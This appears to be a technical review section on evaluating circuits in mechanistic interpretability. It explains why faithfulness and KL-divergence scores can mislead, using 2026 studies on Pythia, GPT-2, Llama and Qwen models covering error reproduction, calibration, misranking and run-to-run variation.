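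A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still give the wrong probabilities, because the score depends on only two logits. Suppose the full model gives tokens A to D logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the circuit gives them 3, 1, 3 and 2. The difference between A and B is 2 in both cases. If that difference is 0 in the empty circuit, the faithfulness is 1. But A's probability is 0.839 in the full model and 0.399 in the circuit, where C is equally likely.

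Averaging over prompts hides a second kind of error. If the model's logit difference is 4 on nine prompts and −1 on a tenth, where it gives the wrong answer, the average is 3.5. A circuit with a difference of 3.5 on all ten prompts has a faithfulness of 1 even though it gets the tenth prompt right.

The KL divergence between the two output distributions avoids the first problem. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to prune connections from GPT-2 small, turns it into a score, 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence when every connection is cut. The score therefore still depends on how poorly the empty circuit performs. If KL_cut is 5, a circuit with a divergence of 0.5 scores 0.9. That divergence is large, because tokens drawn from the full model's distribution are, on a geometric average, only 61% as probable under the circuit.

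Removing parts of a model can also improve its answers. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which post-trains models to concentrate a behaviour in its circuit, the median circuit for subject-verb agreement answered 77.7% of the test prompts correctly, compared with 76.4% for the original model. Agreement also had the highest median KL divergence of any task between the circuit and its post-trained model, at 0.254, compared with 0.048 for IOI. The paper's explanation is that ablation removes pathways that favour wrong answers.

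### The right token with the wrong probability

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should repeat the sixth. They used ACDC (Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which goes through the connections one at a time and discards a connection if replacing it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold.

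In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt it came from. The full models were right at least 92.9% of the time. The table gives the KL divergence for the circuits that Makou and colleagues used to choose each threshold.

| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept | ACDC threshold | KL divergence |
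|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 0.00158 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 0.00063 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 0.00025 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 0.00158 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 0.00063 | 0.50 |

Across the study's 75 circuits, the divergence ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. A circuit can have a divergence of 0.5 and still be highly accurate. For example, if the full model is almost certain of the right word and the circuit gives it a probability of 0.61, the divergence is about 0.5 but the top prediction is unchanged.

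The rise with model size is partly a result of the search. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, and larger models usually have more connections to remove. ACDC used the same threshold for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, but removed about 10,000 connections from the first and 78,500 from the second. In Pythia-1.4B, the final divergence of 0.50 averages 0.0000064 per removal, about 1% of what the threshold allows. Thousands of removals with small individual effects can therefore add up to a large change.

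The accuracy figures also depend on which connections the test keeps. Makou and colleagues kept only those that ACDC had selected. The looser test used in many studies, which keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Circuits that do not make the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model chooses its answers should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by measuring how often circuits and models agree, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On IOI, they compared only the logits of the two names, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

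The next table shows results for four circuits when the signals outside them are replaced by averages. The agreement on correct prompts is derived from the published gaps between the two rates. Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off, and its row gives the average of three runs.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
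|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing a name at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they usually choose the correct name when the model chooses the wrong one. The circuit with the highest faithfulness reproduces the fewest errors. Because the model rarely makes errors, the 26-head circuit still agrees with it on almost 99% of prompts.

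All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, including on its errors. But only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts were errors, so a circuit could miss them with little effect on its overall match. In a follow-up search with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues found a circuit that agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts it answered correctly and 9.3% of its errors. When they gave errors half of the total weight in the search, agreement fell to 91.0% on correct answers and rose to 37.0% on errors. At the natural error rate, the second circuit would match about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts than the first, but about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

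Errors tend to occur where the two names have similar logits, so a small disturbance can flip the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct prompt on which the model's margin was about equally small. The 26-head circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct prompts but only 14.8% of the errors, so close margins do not explain its failure on errors. Some other circuits do fail because of close margins. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and 46.7% of correct answers with margins matched to the errors.

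The pattern does not always hold either. In a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, a circuit found with EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. That model is wrong on about 35% of the prompts, so the prompts used in a circuit search include many more errors than they do on IOI.

### How much can an adjusted output repair?

A circuit could miss errors because it lacks part of the mechanism, or only because its outputs are miscalibrated. Multiplying all of a circuit's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence, and therefore its KL divergence, but not which name has the higher logit. Fitting such a scale to the Pythia circuits would show how much of their divergence comes from confidence alone. Changing a circuit's answers requires adding a constant to one name's logit, which is the same as moving the threshold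 for choosing that name.

In this example, the entries are the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's on four prompts, two of which the model gets wrong.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 1, shifted by −2 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 2, shifted by −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
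| 4 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Both circuits have the same average, so their faithfulness is equal, and neither reproduces any of the model's errors. The shift corrects circuit 1 completely. In circuit 2 it recovers one error, misses the other and makes a correct answer wrong. A shift of −4 would recover both errors but would still make that correct answer wrong. No shift can correct circuit 2 completely, because its value for prompt 3, which the model gets right, is lower than its values for prompts 1 and 2, which the model gets wrong. The circuit is missing whatever makes prompts 1 and 2 harder for the model than prompt 3.

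Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit misses most of the model's errors, mainly because it leaves out attention heads. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors and the circuit reproduced 32 of them. Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing heads and restored them at 63 combinations of head and position in the sentence. The extended circuit reproduced 169 errors, while its agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Adding a constant shift towards the repeated name to the original circuit, set to give the same agreement on those prompts, reproduced only 46 errors. The shift therefore recovered 14 additional errors and the restored heads recovered 137, so calibration accounts for about a tenth of the recoverable gap.

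That fraction is approximate. The search chose among 3,574 possible additions to reproduce the model's errors, whereas the shift has one adjustable number. Random extensions of matching structure reproduced a median of 29.33% of the errors, so restoring almost any heads helps somewhat. The extension also lost 106 correct answers, for a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. On a further 5,200 prompts, its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points.

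The traced effects are better evidence that something was missing from the circuit. Some of the restored signals carry information about the object in the sentence. In "Courtney gave a bone to", replacing the information from "bone" with that from "snack" restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. Holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed removed the correction in 68 of these cases, so the object acts partly by changing the signal that steers the name movers. Copying only this changed signal into the queries of the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The circuit already included the heads that write the wrong name, but it lacked the inputs that cause them to write it.

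In other circuits, calibration accounts for more. For a circuit with 2% of the connections in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate constant for each answer letter on multiple-choice science questions. On 169 held-out questions, agreement on errors rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. Both rates improved, so the original circuit had a systematic preference for some letters. On IOI, replacing the signals outside a circuit with averages taken from error prompts also recovered errors, but a constant shift recovered at least as many with about the same drawbacks, so the recovery is not evidence that the replacement restored a mechanism.

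### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness both to judge circuits and to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is a reliable way to choose between two circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from different prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer. For Greater-Than, they counted valid answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence does worse on the second measure.

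The table covers circuits for four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI and Greater-Than. Each pair comes from repeated runs of the same search method on the same task. The last column is the average loss in answers from following the score when it was wrong.

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
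| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP (learned on/off masks) | 13.2% | 1.96 |

The losses are small. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a task with one answer per prompt has 300 answers, so one percentage point is three answers. Some of these reversals are therefore probably between circuits of nearly equal quality. The second measure does not show the mechanism directly either, because it also replaces outside signals. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence and agreement on the top answer can rank circuits differently without either being wrong.

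Other scores failed about as often. Over all the methods, the KL score misranked 18.0% of the pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%. The replacement signals mattered more than the choice of score. The KL score misranked 27.6% of the pairs when the signals were averages and 41.2% when they were zeros. In a separate test on Greater-Than, with circuits made by swapping parts of a published one, the score with zeros misranked 53.4% of the pairs, and the average loss of 25.5 points was too large to be noise.

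Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, and the circuit that tolerates this better may get a better score. They tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the outside signals to their values in the full model. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring signals to about 5% of the receiving components was enough.

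This shows that the replacements can cause a wrong ranking, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do, because the search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and needed only one success. The same procedure might reverse some correct rankings too.

### Variation across prompts and runs

Repeating a circuit search can produce a different circuit. When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times, with new prompts of the same kind each time, pairs of circuits from Pythia-70M shared an average of 79.5% of their combined connections, but pairs from Pythia-1.4B shared only 38.5%. The circuits still behaved alike. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

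Their experiment also shows how strongly connections can interact. They searched separately with rare and common words, then took the connections found in only one condition. These connections had 0% accuracy on their own, but adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.76, depending on the model. They helped almost as much with words of other frequencies, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs. How much a connection improves accuracy therefore depends on which others are present, and ACDC selects from many that can serve the same function.

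Wu and colleagues found that part of the variation in circuits between samples of prompts comes from the scoring method. On three tasks in GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits chosen by conductance overlapped at least as much between samples as those chosen by EAP-IG. The wording of the prompts made a larger difference. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits of individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups.

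An averaged score does not reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from equal numbers of addition prompts and prompts about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on one task alone failed on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. In the mixed circuit, 15% of the connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit, so it was largely two separate mechanisms.

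A circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another version. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

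How consistently a task uses the same components across prompts also depends on the size of the component. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of components for each prompt and measured what share of them were also selected on at least half of the task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP layers and 3.9% for individual neurons. An average over prompts can therefore describe the heads and layers that a task uses, but few of the neurons.

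Faithfulness scores for individual prompts can vary for a reason that has little to do with the circuit, because faithfulness divides by the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.2. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the distance from a perfect score was 0.267 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed, and the unnormalized gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.
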